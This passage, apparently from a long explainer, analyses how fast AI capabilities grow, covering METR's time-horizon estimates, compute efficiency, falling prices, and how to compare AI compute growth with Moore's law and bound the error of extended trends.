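METR then runs the AI model six times on every task and checks the results for cheating. It fits a logistic curve to the outcomes:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length for a human. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). With *a* = 4.09, *b* = 0.693 and *t* in minutes, it is 60 minutes. With these values, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The model then has a 20% chance on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute one, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

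A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, and AI models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

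The result also depends on which people are timed. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, as a new employee would. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. Timing the engineers instead would make the horizons on such tasks about a tenth as long. But if the ratio were the same for short and long tasks, the growth rate wouldn't change, because dividing every horizon by ten doesn't change the slope of a log-linear fit.

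### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3× a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, replaced the original 170 tasks with the set of 228 and gave doubling times for several periods. The table adds the yearly multiples, with METR's intervals in brackets where it gave them.

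| Models released | Original 170 tasks | New set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223), 3.6× a year | 196 days, 3.6× a year |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211), 4.6× a year | 131 days (107–161), 6.9× a year |
| Since 2024 | 109 days, 10× a year | 89 days, 17× a year |

The often-quoted doubling time of about four months is the 131 days in the middle row. With the original tasks, measuring from 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 165 days. Switching to the new tasks then shortens it to 131 days. This second step accounts for slightly more than half of the total change on a logarithmic scale.

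The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, so the two columns don't cover quite the same models. The figure since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR had no new results for models from before 2023 and kept its old results for them.

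A shorter doubling time for a later period is consistent with faster progress. But with the original tasks, the intervals for the periods since 2019 and since 2023 overlap heavily. The stronger evidence for a speedup comes from the new tasks and from the short period since 2024, for which METR gave no interval.

Estimates for such short periods can change within months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR estimated 109 days for the whole period since 2024 on the original tasks. The models released in between probably explain much of the difference.

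*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, or 10× a year. This is faster than the earlier estimate of four months but slower than METR's January figure of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models since 2024, so it may not show a further speedup. METR has also changed the tasks again, adding much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

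The endpoint method gives a slightly slower rate. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. A 27-fold increase in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, although the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. Time horizons have therefore grown faster in recent years than their 2019 to 2025 average, but these figures are weak evidence that growth sped up again during 2026.

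### How reliable the horizons are

The horizon of a single model is much less certain than the trend. METR's January estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The task set had too few difficult tasks for a precise estimate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. METR later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

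*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because most of these errors shift short and long horizons by similar proportions.

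An error in measured task length that grows with the length of the task would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler gives an example: if METR assigned its stronger contractors to the harder tasks, their quick work would make long tasks look too short, and growth in the horizon would look slower than it was. He couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

Lewis suspects that the way METR combines its tasks explains some of the apparent speedup in 2024. The shortest tasks are single actions, whereas the longer ones need many steps to go right. If a task has ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole task from 35% to 60%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like sudden progress once models reach the longer tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that the models' underlying ability improved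 faster in 2024. It matters less for predicting how soon AI could complete long tasks, because the length of the tasks models could complete did grow faster.

### Whether twice the horizon means twice the ability

A model with a one-hour horizon may not be twice as capable as one with a half-hour horizon. Nguyen and Fithian used which AI models solved each task to estimate how hard it is for AI, and compared this with how long it takes humans. The two generally rise together, but tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they point out that a horizon is a statistical estimate, whereas Moore's law concerns a physical quantity that one can count.

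Lewis takes the doubt further by questioning whether ability is proportional to the horizon. By METR's later figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Lewis finds that absurd and suggests that the time humans need grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task. Exponential growth in the horizon would then correspond to roughly steady growth in ability. This suggestion also fits his observation that the horizon doubles with roughly every 6 percentage points gained on METR's tasks.

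Despite this objection, the time horizon's growth rate is a valid measure of how fast task length is increasing. But a horizon that grew 10× in a year doesn't show that AI became ten times as capable. Transistor counts have the same limitation as a measure of how useful a chip is.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined how far the trend extends to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely. The method works poorly in some areas. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that, for questions about videos, how long a question took humans was a poor guide to whether AI could answer it. They also cite later research that found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

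METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in November 2026, its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The horizons based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long as those the two companies measured.

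A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and Naam estimated the METR horizons from ECI scores instead of measuring them. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a doubling time of 3.6 months applies to ordinary work.

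### The compute needed for a fixed result

Measures of algorithmic efficiency avoid the problem of measuring ability by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute developers need to reach it. Better designs, training methods and data reduce this amount over time. Because the amount is measured in FLOP, the reduction can validly be expressed as a percentage or a multiple.

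OpenAI estimated in 2020 that matching AlexNet's accuracy at recognizing images took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. It also gave figures for a translation system and two game-playing systems, including AlphaGo Zero. The last column converts each reduction into a yearly rate.

| Result to match | Reduction in compute | Period | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image recognition | 44× | 7 years | 1.7× |
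| A 2014 system for English–French translation | 61× | 3 years | 3.9× |
| AlphaGo Zero, the game of Go | 8× | 1 year | 8× |
| OpenAI Five, the video game Dota 2 | 5× | 3 months | 625× |

The 625× for OpenAI Five comes from annualizing a single saving. Its developers trained a new version with a fifth of the compute three months later, partly because they already knew what worked. The seven-year figure is a much better guide to a sustained rate.

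Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a reduction of 2.8× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×. Performance here means how well a model predicts text, so the estimate doesn't cover skills that models gain from later training, such as reasoning through a problem.

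The performance level chosen affects the rate even over long periods. Some improvements save a larger share of compute in large models than in small ones, so a demanding target gives a faster rate than an easy one. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and counting only the small model's compute then overstates the saving.

Researchers sometimes multiply the growth in training compute by the gain in efficiency and call the result growth in effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency improves 2.8× a year, effective compute would grow 14× a year. Lewis accepts this as a way to compare training methods but warns that ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable.

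### The price of a fixed level of capability

The price of using AI can be measured similarly, by recording the lowest price per token at each date among models that reach a chosen benchmark score. Epoch AI found in 2025 that these prices had fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell by about 40× a year. These declines are easier to compare as multiples than as percentages, because a 9× decline is a fall of 89% and a 900× decline is a fall of 99.9%.

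An example with three imaginary models shows why the milestone matters so much.

| Model | Release | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 50% | $40 |
| B | January 2024 | 70% | $40 |
| C | January 2025 | 72% | $0.40 |

The price of a score of at least 50% falls from $40 to $0.40 in two years, or by 10× a year. The price of at least 70% also falls 100-fold, but in one year. Both series end with the same cheap model, but the one for the harder milestone starts later. The price of at least 72% has no decline to measure yet. Recent milestones therefore tend to give the most extreme rates from the shortest records. A price that drops 30-fold in six months is falling at 900× a year, but that is weak evidence about the next six months. Epoch cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

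*The price of AI is crashing* (Martindale, 2026), a September 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, describes an analysis in which the price of AI fell faster than Moore's law and faster than the costs of computing, DNA sequencing and lithium batteries. Epoch's figures support the general claim. Even the slowest decline they show, 9× a year, is far faster than the 1.58× a year that Moore expected in 1965 for the cost of components. The size of the lead is much less certain, because it varies 100-fold depending on the milestone. Unlike a kilowatt-hour of battery storage, which is the same product every year, "intelligence" has a price only after someone has chosen a test and a score.

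Falling prices also have several causes. Chip performance per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year, or 0.17 OOM. Even the slowest price decline, 9×, is 0.95 OOM, so better hardware would explain less than a fifth of it. More efficient models and software account for much of the rest, but companies can also cut prices by accepting lower profits to win customers. A lower price per token may not make a finished task cheaper, because a reasoning model may write ten times as many tokens to answer a question, which would cancel a tenfold price drop.

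### The closest counterpart to chip performance

The price of a fixed capability most closely resembles the price-performance of chips, because both describe what a buyer pays for a given result. Algorithmic efficiency is closer to an engineering measure such as transistor density, since profits and discounts don't affect it. Neither measures progress at the frontier, and both could keep improving at the same rate if developers stopped making better models and only made existing ones cheaper.

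Of the measures here that follow the frontier, only the time horizon has both a true zero and a familiar unit. That makes it the best choice for describing how fast the abilities of the best models are growing, provided the description names the tasks and the period. It would be a poor choice for a claim about economic value, for which Lewis considers money the least bad measure. Lewis also notes that time horizons and economic value are only loosely linked. While horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software developers first found that AI slowed them down by about 20%, then found, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%.

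## Comparing an AI growth rate with Moore's law

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, while Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, is growth of 1.41× a year. AI compute therefore grows 3.5 times as fast if one compares annual growth factors, 4.6 times as fast if one compares doubling times, and 9.7 times as fast if one compares annual percentage increases (400% and 41%). Over ten years, the 3.5-fold annual gap compounds to about 300,000-fold. Most of this lead comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

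### How to make the comparison

1. Name the quantity on each side. Moore's law in the strict sense counts transistors on a chip. The AI quantity may be the compute of a training run, the speed of a chip or the price of an answer.
2. Match the unit. Both rates should describe one chip, one dollar, one project or the whole world.
3. Match the window and the sample. A rate for record training runs since 2020 belongs beside a rate for the largest chips since 2020, not beside an average for all processors since 1971.
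4. Use the measured growth of transistor counts if the claim is about what chips actually did. The two-year doubling is a fixed yardstick, and a comparison that uses it should call it one.
5. Choose a form of ratio and name it.
6. Give the uncertainty of the ratio, which depends on the errors in both rates.

Mismatched units cause the largest errors. The table shows how many times each of four AI quantities doubles in two years, the doubling time under Moore's law.

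| Quantity | Unit | Growth per year | Doublings in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs | One chip | 1.62× | 1.4 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | One dollar | 1.49× | 1.2 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | World | 2.5× | 2.6 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | One project | 5× | 4.6 |

Only the GPU row describes a single chip, as Moore's law does. A fair comparison for worldwide chip sales would be the total number of transistors the industry ships, which also rises when factories make more chips. A training run has no natural counterpart, so comparing it with Moore's law means comparing it with an imaginary project that always uses the same number of chips for the same length of time, and whose compute grows only because each chip improves.

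### Four answers from the same two rates

Let *m* be the factor by which the AI quantity grows each year, and *k* the same factor for Moore's law. The last column of the table uses the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute, 4× to 6× a year.

| Form of ratio | Formula | At 5× a year | At 4× to 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly multiples | *m* / *k* | 3.5 | 2.8 to 4.2 |
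| Percentages | (*m* − 1) / (*k* − 1) | 9.7 | 7.2 to 12.1 |
| Logarithmic rates, or doubling times | ln *m* / ln *k* | 4.6 | 4.0 to 5.2 |
| Cumulative growth over ten years | (*m* / *k*)¹⁰ | 305,000 | 33,000 to 1.9 million |

The ratio of yearly multiples measures how fast the gap widens. If a developer's training run and the imaginary Moore's law project start equal, the run is 3.5 times as large as the project after one year and 12.5 times as large after two.

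The ratio of percentages compares how much each quantity adds in one year. Starting from 100 units, training compute gains 400 units and the Moore's law project gains 41. This ratio is useful for questions about next year's extra chips or electricity, but it means little over longer periods.

The logarithmic ratio is how many times longer the slower trend takes to reach the same total growth. Growing 1,000-fold takes 4.3 years at 5× a year and 19.9 years at a doubling every two years, which is 4.6 times as long. This ratio is the same for any other growth target.

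The cumulative ratio gives the total gap after a stated number of years. It is meaningless without the number of years, because the same two rates give a ratio of 552 after five years and 305,000 after ten. The ten-year ratio is close to OpenAI's figure of 300,000 only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the growth of training compute over about five years, before dividing by the growth Moore's law predicts.

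### Why the logarithmic ratio is the most stable

Growth is stated per year by convention, and could equally be stated per month or per decade. The choice of period changes the ratio of multiples and the ratio of percentages, but not the logarithmic ratio.

| Growth stated per | Ratio of multiples | Ratio of percentages | Logarithmic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Year | 3.5 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
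| Two years | 12.5 | 24 | 4.6 |
| Ten years | 305,000 | 315,000 | 4.6 |

A comparison of percentages also depends on whether they measure the fall in price or the matching rise in what a dollar buys. In an essay quoted by Willison, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10× a year, and compared this with Moore's law at "2x every 18 months". At these rates, prices fall 90% and 37% a year, a ratio of 2.4, while the amount a dollar buys rises 900% and 59%, a ratio of 15. The ratio of the logarithms of the annual factors is 5.0 either way, or 6.6 if Moore's law is taken as a doubling every two years.

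Altman's figure of 18 months for Moore's law is easier to defend for prices than for transistor counts, because Moore's 1965 forecast for component costs implies the same rate. His figure of 10× a year for AI is lower than his own example implies. He cited a drop of about 150× in the price per token between early 2023 and mid-2024, which is 28× a year even if it took a full 18 months.

Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, gave a more general argument for logarithms. They wanted a measure *H* of relative change that adds up over successive steps, so that a change by a factor *p* followed by a change by a factor *q* satisfies

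*H*(*pq*) = *H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*)

The only continuous solutions are multiples of the logarithm, *H*(*p*) = *c* ln *p*. The constant *c* cancels when one divides one rate by another, so the ratio is the same in any base. Logarithms also turn products into sums, which lets one divide growth among its causes. In Finnish trade statistics, for example, export prices rose 12.3% and volumes 9.9%, but the value of exports rose 23.4%, more than the sum of the two. In logarithms, multiplied by 100, the price and volume increases are 11.6 and 9.4, which add up to the 21.0 increase in value.

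The logarithmic ratio is also the least sensitive to errors in the AI rate. Raising that rate from 4× to 6× a year increases the logarithmic ratio by 29% but multiplies the ten-year cumulative ratio by 58.

This measure can mislead when the reference rate is slow. If transistor counts grew only 10% a year, training compute growing 5× a year would be growing 17 times as fast. If transistor counts stopped growing, the ratio would be infinite, although nothing about AI had changed, while the ratio of yearly multiples would be 5.

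The measured rate of Moore's law therefore matters. The Stochastic Parrot's regression for 2017–2026, the closest match to a window that starts in 2020, shows transistor counts doubling every 1.87 years, which lowers the ratio from 4.6 to 4.3. The fit for 2009–2026 shows them doubling every 2.44 years, which raises the ratio to 5.7.

If the errors in the two doubling times are independent, with relative sizes *a* and *b*, the relative error in their ratio is √(*a*² + *b*²). At 90% confidence, the doubling time of training compute is uncertain by about 13% and that of transistor counts since 2017 by about 20%, so their ratio is uncertain by about 24%. The ratio of 4.3 therefore has an interval of roughly 3.4 to 5.5. Most of that uncertainty comes from Moore's law, which people usually treat as exact in these comparisons.

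### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Training compute can grow through faster chips, more chips or longer training runs. Epoch AI fitted a separate log-linear trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018. The ranges in the table span the 10th to 90th percentiles of 500 bootstrap samples.

| Factor | Growth per year | Natural log | Share of growth | Doublings in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
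| Speed per chip | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 0.34 | 27% | 1.0 |
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 0.52 | 41% | 1.5 |
| Training time | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 0.43 | 33% | 1.2 |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | 1.29 | 100% | 3.7 |

Each share is the factor's logarithm divided by the sum of all three.

The product, 3.65× a year, is lower than the 4.17× that Epoch found by fitting training compute directly. Developers disclose different details about different models, so each of the three trends is based on a different set of models. For example, if the developers of the largest models published their training times but not their chip counts, the trend in chip counts would be based on smaller models and rise too slowly. Epoch therefore also multiplied the three factors for only the models where it knew all of them. That product grew 4.27× a year, and its difference from 4.17× was not statistically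 significant. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compute estimates for some models come from multiplying chips, time and speed, so the two figures have to match for those models.

Utilization is a possible fourth factor. Among the 22 models for which Epoch had estimates, utilization rose about 1.1× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0× to 1.2×, and would account for about 7% of the growth. Epoch left it out because the sample was small and the trend was slight.

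Speed per chip grew at almost exactly the rate of a two-year doubling, with a range corresponding to doubling times between 21 and 27 months. The match is partly luck, since the trend is in arithmetic speed rather than transistor counts, and it depends on the starting year. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the rate to 1.6× per year, perhaps because the earlier window includes more of the jump from Nvidia's first tensor cores. The division among the factors is otherwise fairly stable. Using the five largest models instead of the ten largest raises the share attributed to the number of chips from 40% to 48%.

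If a developer had kept the number of chips and the length of training constant since 2018, its training compute would have grown at about the pace of Moore's law. In the three-factor account, the rest of the growth comes from more chips and longer runs. After seven years at these rates, chips would be 11 times as fast, developers would use 39 times as many of them, and training runs would last 20 times as long.

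Running longer has an optimum. A run that has to finish on a fixed date and lasts *T* years must start *T* years earlier, with the hardware and training methods of that time. If these improve at a continuous rate *g*, the useful result is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

which is largest at *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI uses improvements of 3× a year for training methods and 1.35× for hardware price-performance. Then *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in the two rates widens this to between 6 and 14 months. No such optimum applies to the number of chips, which depends mainly on what a developer can buy, power and connect.

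### OpenAI's comparison, recalculated

OpenAI's 2018 analysis compared a 300,000-fold rise in training compute with 12-fold growth under Moore's law. OpenAI later corrected the 12-fold figure to 7-fold by using a doubling time of two years instead of 18 months. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, and OpenAI gives 0.0058 for AlexNet. The ratio is about 320,000, which roughly reproduces OpenAI's figure for the rise in training compute.

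Both Moore's law figures, 12-fold for an 18-month doubling and 7-fold for a two-year doubling, are slightly too high. Epoch AI dates AlexNet to September 30, 2012, and AlphaGo Zero to October 18, 2017. Over those 60.6 months, the two doubling times give 10.3-fold and 5.8-fold growth. The 12 probably came from the fitted trend instead. In the original wording, preserved by AI Impacts, training compute doubled every 3.5 months, a rate at which 300,000-fold growth takes 64 months. An 18-month doubling gives 11.6-fold growth over that period, but a two-year doubling gives 6.3-fold, so the 7 is still a little high.

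| Version | AI compute | Moore's law | Cumulative ratio | Logarithmic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version | 300,000× | 12× | 25,000 | 5.1 |
| OpenAI, corrected | 300,000× | 7× | 43,000 | 6.5 |
| Exact dates, 18-month doubling | 320,000× | 10.3× | 31,000 | 5.4 |
| Exact dates, two-year doubling | 320,000× | 5.8× | 56,000 | 7.2 |
| Epoch's current figure for AlphaGo Zero | 1,400× | 5.8× | 240 | 4.1 |
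| Epoch's largest run up to that date | 14,000× | 5.8× | 2,400 | 5.5 |

The correction was right because OpenAI named Moore's law, and Moore's doubling time was two years. The correction matters much less than whether AlphaGo Zero's compute includes the games it played to generate its own training data. OpenAI counted those games, while Epoch's current figure probably excludes them. The last row uses Google's 2016 translation system, which held the compute record by Epoch's count.

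The cumulative ratio ranges from 240 to 56,000, depending on the version. The logarithmic ratio ranges from 4.1 to 7.2, so training compute grew several times as fast as Moore's law in every version.

Correcting the doubling time also left the mismatch of units in place, because training compute can grow by adding chips, while Moore's law describes a single chip. OpenAI's published inputs show how much this mattered. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for about 5.5 days. Google's 2016 search for good network designs ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days. Each of Google's GPUs had a peak speed of 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, compared with 1.58 × 10¹² for each of AlexNet's. The number of chips had risen 400-fold, the training time 5.1-fold and the speed per chip 2.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips contributed 70% of the growth and the speed per chip 11%. These are only two runs, and the 70% is probably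 higher than in a typical run of the time, because the Google search tried 12,800 separate networks and was therefore unusually easy to spread over many chips.

### Whether bought compute should count

OpenAI openly attributed the trend mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It argued that the compute used to train a single model is still the right measure because it probably tracks the power of the best models better than the speed of one GPU or the size of the largest data center. Using a few fast chips instead of many slow ones does not make a model better if the total compute is the same. Epoch AI similarly calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale.

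Growth in chip counts also comes partly from engineering progress, not just higher spending. According to OpenAI, large training runs between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, and dividing the data among more of them brought diminishing returns. Faster connections between chips and training methods that process more examples at once then made it practical to use more GPUs.

One objection to comparing AI growth rates with Moore's law is that spending can grow quickly without any improvement in technology. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4× a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about two doublings a year, compared with one every two years under Moore's law, so on a logarithmic scale Anthropic's spending has grown about four times as fast.

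Several estimates suggest that higher spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and training compute 5×. Compute per dollar therefore grows 1.43× a year, and spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. The two trends may not cover exactly the same models, but estimates for supercomputers give a similar share. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost every 13, so spending contributed 9/13, or 69%, of the growth in performance.

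Spending's share of the growth was probably higher still in the years OpenAI analyzed. Carey compared compute that grew tenfold about every 0.97 years with hardware prices that fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and concluded that the cost of the largest runs rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. But Carey mistakenly subtracted a rate from a time. Compute grew by 1.03 OOM a year and prices fell by 0.08 to 0.25 OOM a year, so cost rose by 0.78 to 0.95 OOM a year, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. Spending therefore accounted for 76% to 92% of the growth in compute.

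Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, each unit of it had achieved less than they thought, and its growth was also harder to sustain. At Moore's rate, compute would have grown by 0.76 orders of magnitude (OOM) in the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. It grew by 5.5 OOM, so each OOM yielded about a seventh as much progress as it would have if growth at Moore's rate had produced the same advances. Garfinkel expected AI progress to slow and disappoint, and noted that people in other fields, such as drug research, treat rapidly rising research spending as a bad sign.

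Garfinkel was right that the pace could not last, since growth at the frontier slowed to about 4.2× a year after 2018. But the disappointing results did not follow, and the best public models can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. His arithmetic still holds, but low returns on each order of magnitude of compute matter less while developers can keep adding more.

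The contrast with Moore's law is also weaker than the objection implies, because chip makers needed growing research budgets to keep transistor counts doubling. Garfinkel himself lists semiconductor manufacturing among the fields where economists have found that progress takes more and more research. The difference is that chip makers' research lowered the cost of computing for every later customer, whereas a developer who rents twice as many chips for one run has to pay the same again for the next.

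OpenAI's defence is therefore valid for predictions about what AI models will be able to do, but the objection rules out claiming that AI technology itself outpaces Moore's law by the full ratio. A writer can address both points by giving two figures. Training compute has grown about 4.6 times as fast as a two-year doubling, while training compute per dollar has grown at about the same rate as a two-year doubling.

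## Extending a growth rate into the future

Over ten years, growth of 4× a year multiplies a quantity by about 1 million, and growth of 5× a year by nearly 10 million. Both rates lie within Epoch AI's 90% interval for frontier training compute, so a ten-year forecast could be wrong by a factor of nine even if the growth rate stayed constant. Growth rates in AI have changed several times, and forecasts that assumed they wouldn't missed by much more.

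### How an error in the rate compounds

If the continuous growth rate is wrong by δ, a forecast τ years ahead is wrong by a factor of e^(δτ). Growth of 4× and 5× a year corresponds to continuous rates of 1.39 and 1.61, which differ by 0.22. Forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of 1.6 after two years, 3.1 after five and 9.3 after ten.

The same relative error in a doubling time causes a larger forecast error for a fast trend than for a slow one. If a forecaster overestimates the doubling time by 10%, a ten-year forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.4 for a quantity that doubles every two years, and by a factor of 4.3 for training compute, which doubles every 5.2 months.

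### Farmer and Lafond's model

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far one can trust an extended trend when progress is also subject to random shocks. Their model describes the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the natural log of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change), and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Log-linear regression assumes shocks are temporary, so a cost that is unusually low this year should return to the fitted line next year. In a random walk, next year's change starts from this year's cost, so shocks accumulate and the forecast starts from the latest value instead of the fitted line.

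The estimated drift is the total change in *y* divided by the number of yearly changes, *m*, which is the endpoint method in logarithms. For a forecast τ years ahead,

expected squared error = *K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

with *K* estimated from the same data. The term τ comes from future shocks, which would occur even if one knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/*m* comes from the error in the estimated drift, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. The fraction in front allows for the uncertainty in *K*. It equals 2 when *m* is 5 and approaches 1 as the record grows.

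Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, computer hardware and DNA sequencing. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year with only the data available then. Each of the 6,391 forecasts used the previous five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. Allowing each shock to carry over partly into the following year removed the discrepancy.

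The test somewhat favors extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The results therefore apply best to technologies that will keep improving, and forecasters can't know in advance which ones will.

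### Decades of data and a few years of data

The transistor series in this collection covers 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. The log of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year with a *K* of 0.24, so a dollar bought about 1.65 times as many transistors each year. The trend for frontier language models covers five yearly changes, from its start in 2020 to the largest known run in 2025.

The *K* for training compute is harder to choose. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, and fitted two curves to this relation. Extended to growth of 5× a year, the curves give *K* values of 0.71 and 1.24. The table uses the lower value. Its middle row keeps the transistor's *K* to isolate the effect of a short record. Each entry is the factor by which the outcome could lie above or below the central forecast, at 90% confidence.

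| Series | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor cost, 37 yearly changes, *K* = 0.24 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Five yearly changes, *K* = 0.24 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 16 |
| Training compute, five yearly changes, *K* = 0.71 | 13 | 120 | 4,000 |

For the first entry in the last column, τ + τ²/*m* is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7. Its square root is 3.56, and multiplying by 0.24 gives 0.86. A 90% range extends 1.69 times that far in each direction, or 1.44, which is a factor of e^1.44, or 4.2. Letting shocks carry over, as the hindcasts suggest they do, would raise that factor to about 7.

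The 4,000 figure is too uncertain to quote as a forecast error, because training compute has grown nearly twice as fast, on a log scale, as the fastest technology in the sample. But it shows how much a forecast depends on the statistical model. Epoch's interval of 4× to 6× a year implies that a ten-year forecast at 5× could be about nine times too high or six times too low. That interval is narrow because the regression treats the scatter of AI models around the trend line as temporary. Some of it surely is, since the next company doesn't have to start from the size of one company's unusually large model. But a change in budgets or training methods lasts, and the regression interval doesn't account for that.

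Adding more models from the same five years would not help much. In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values, so only a longer record improves the estimate. Starting in 2010 would provide 15 yearly changes and reduce the factor from 4,000 to about 165, but only if the drift had been constant since then.

### When the trend itself shifts

Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts of the costs they studied, roughly as expected if drift is constant. Some of their technologies had breaks in trend, which the model doesn't represent. The hindcast errors include the effect of these breaks, which were too small and rare to ruin the forecasts.

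Growth rates have changed more sharply and more often in AI than under Moore's law. Growth in training compute sped up around 2010, and growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. The total computing power of AI chips sold grew 6× in 2023. Extending that rate for three more years would have predicted 216-fold growth, while the 2.5× a year that Epoch AI has found since then gives 16-fold. An error in the drift, the estimated average growth rate, causes an error in the logarithm of the forecast that grows in proportion to the forecast horizon τ. If the drift keeps changing, the squared error can grow even faster than τ².

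The model also describes unit costs, whereas training compute has grown mainly because developers spent more. A company can redirect that spending when it finds a better use for its chips. Transformer reports that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving users.

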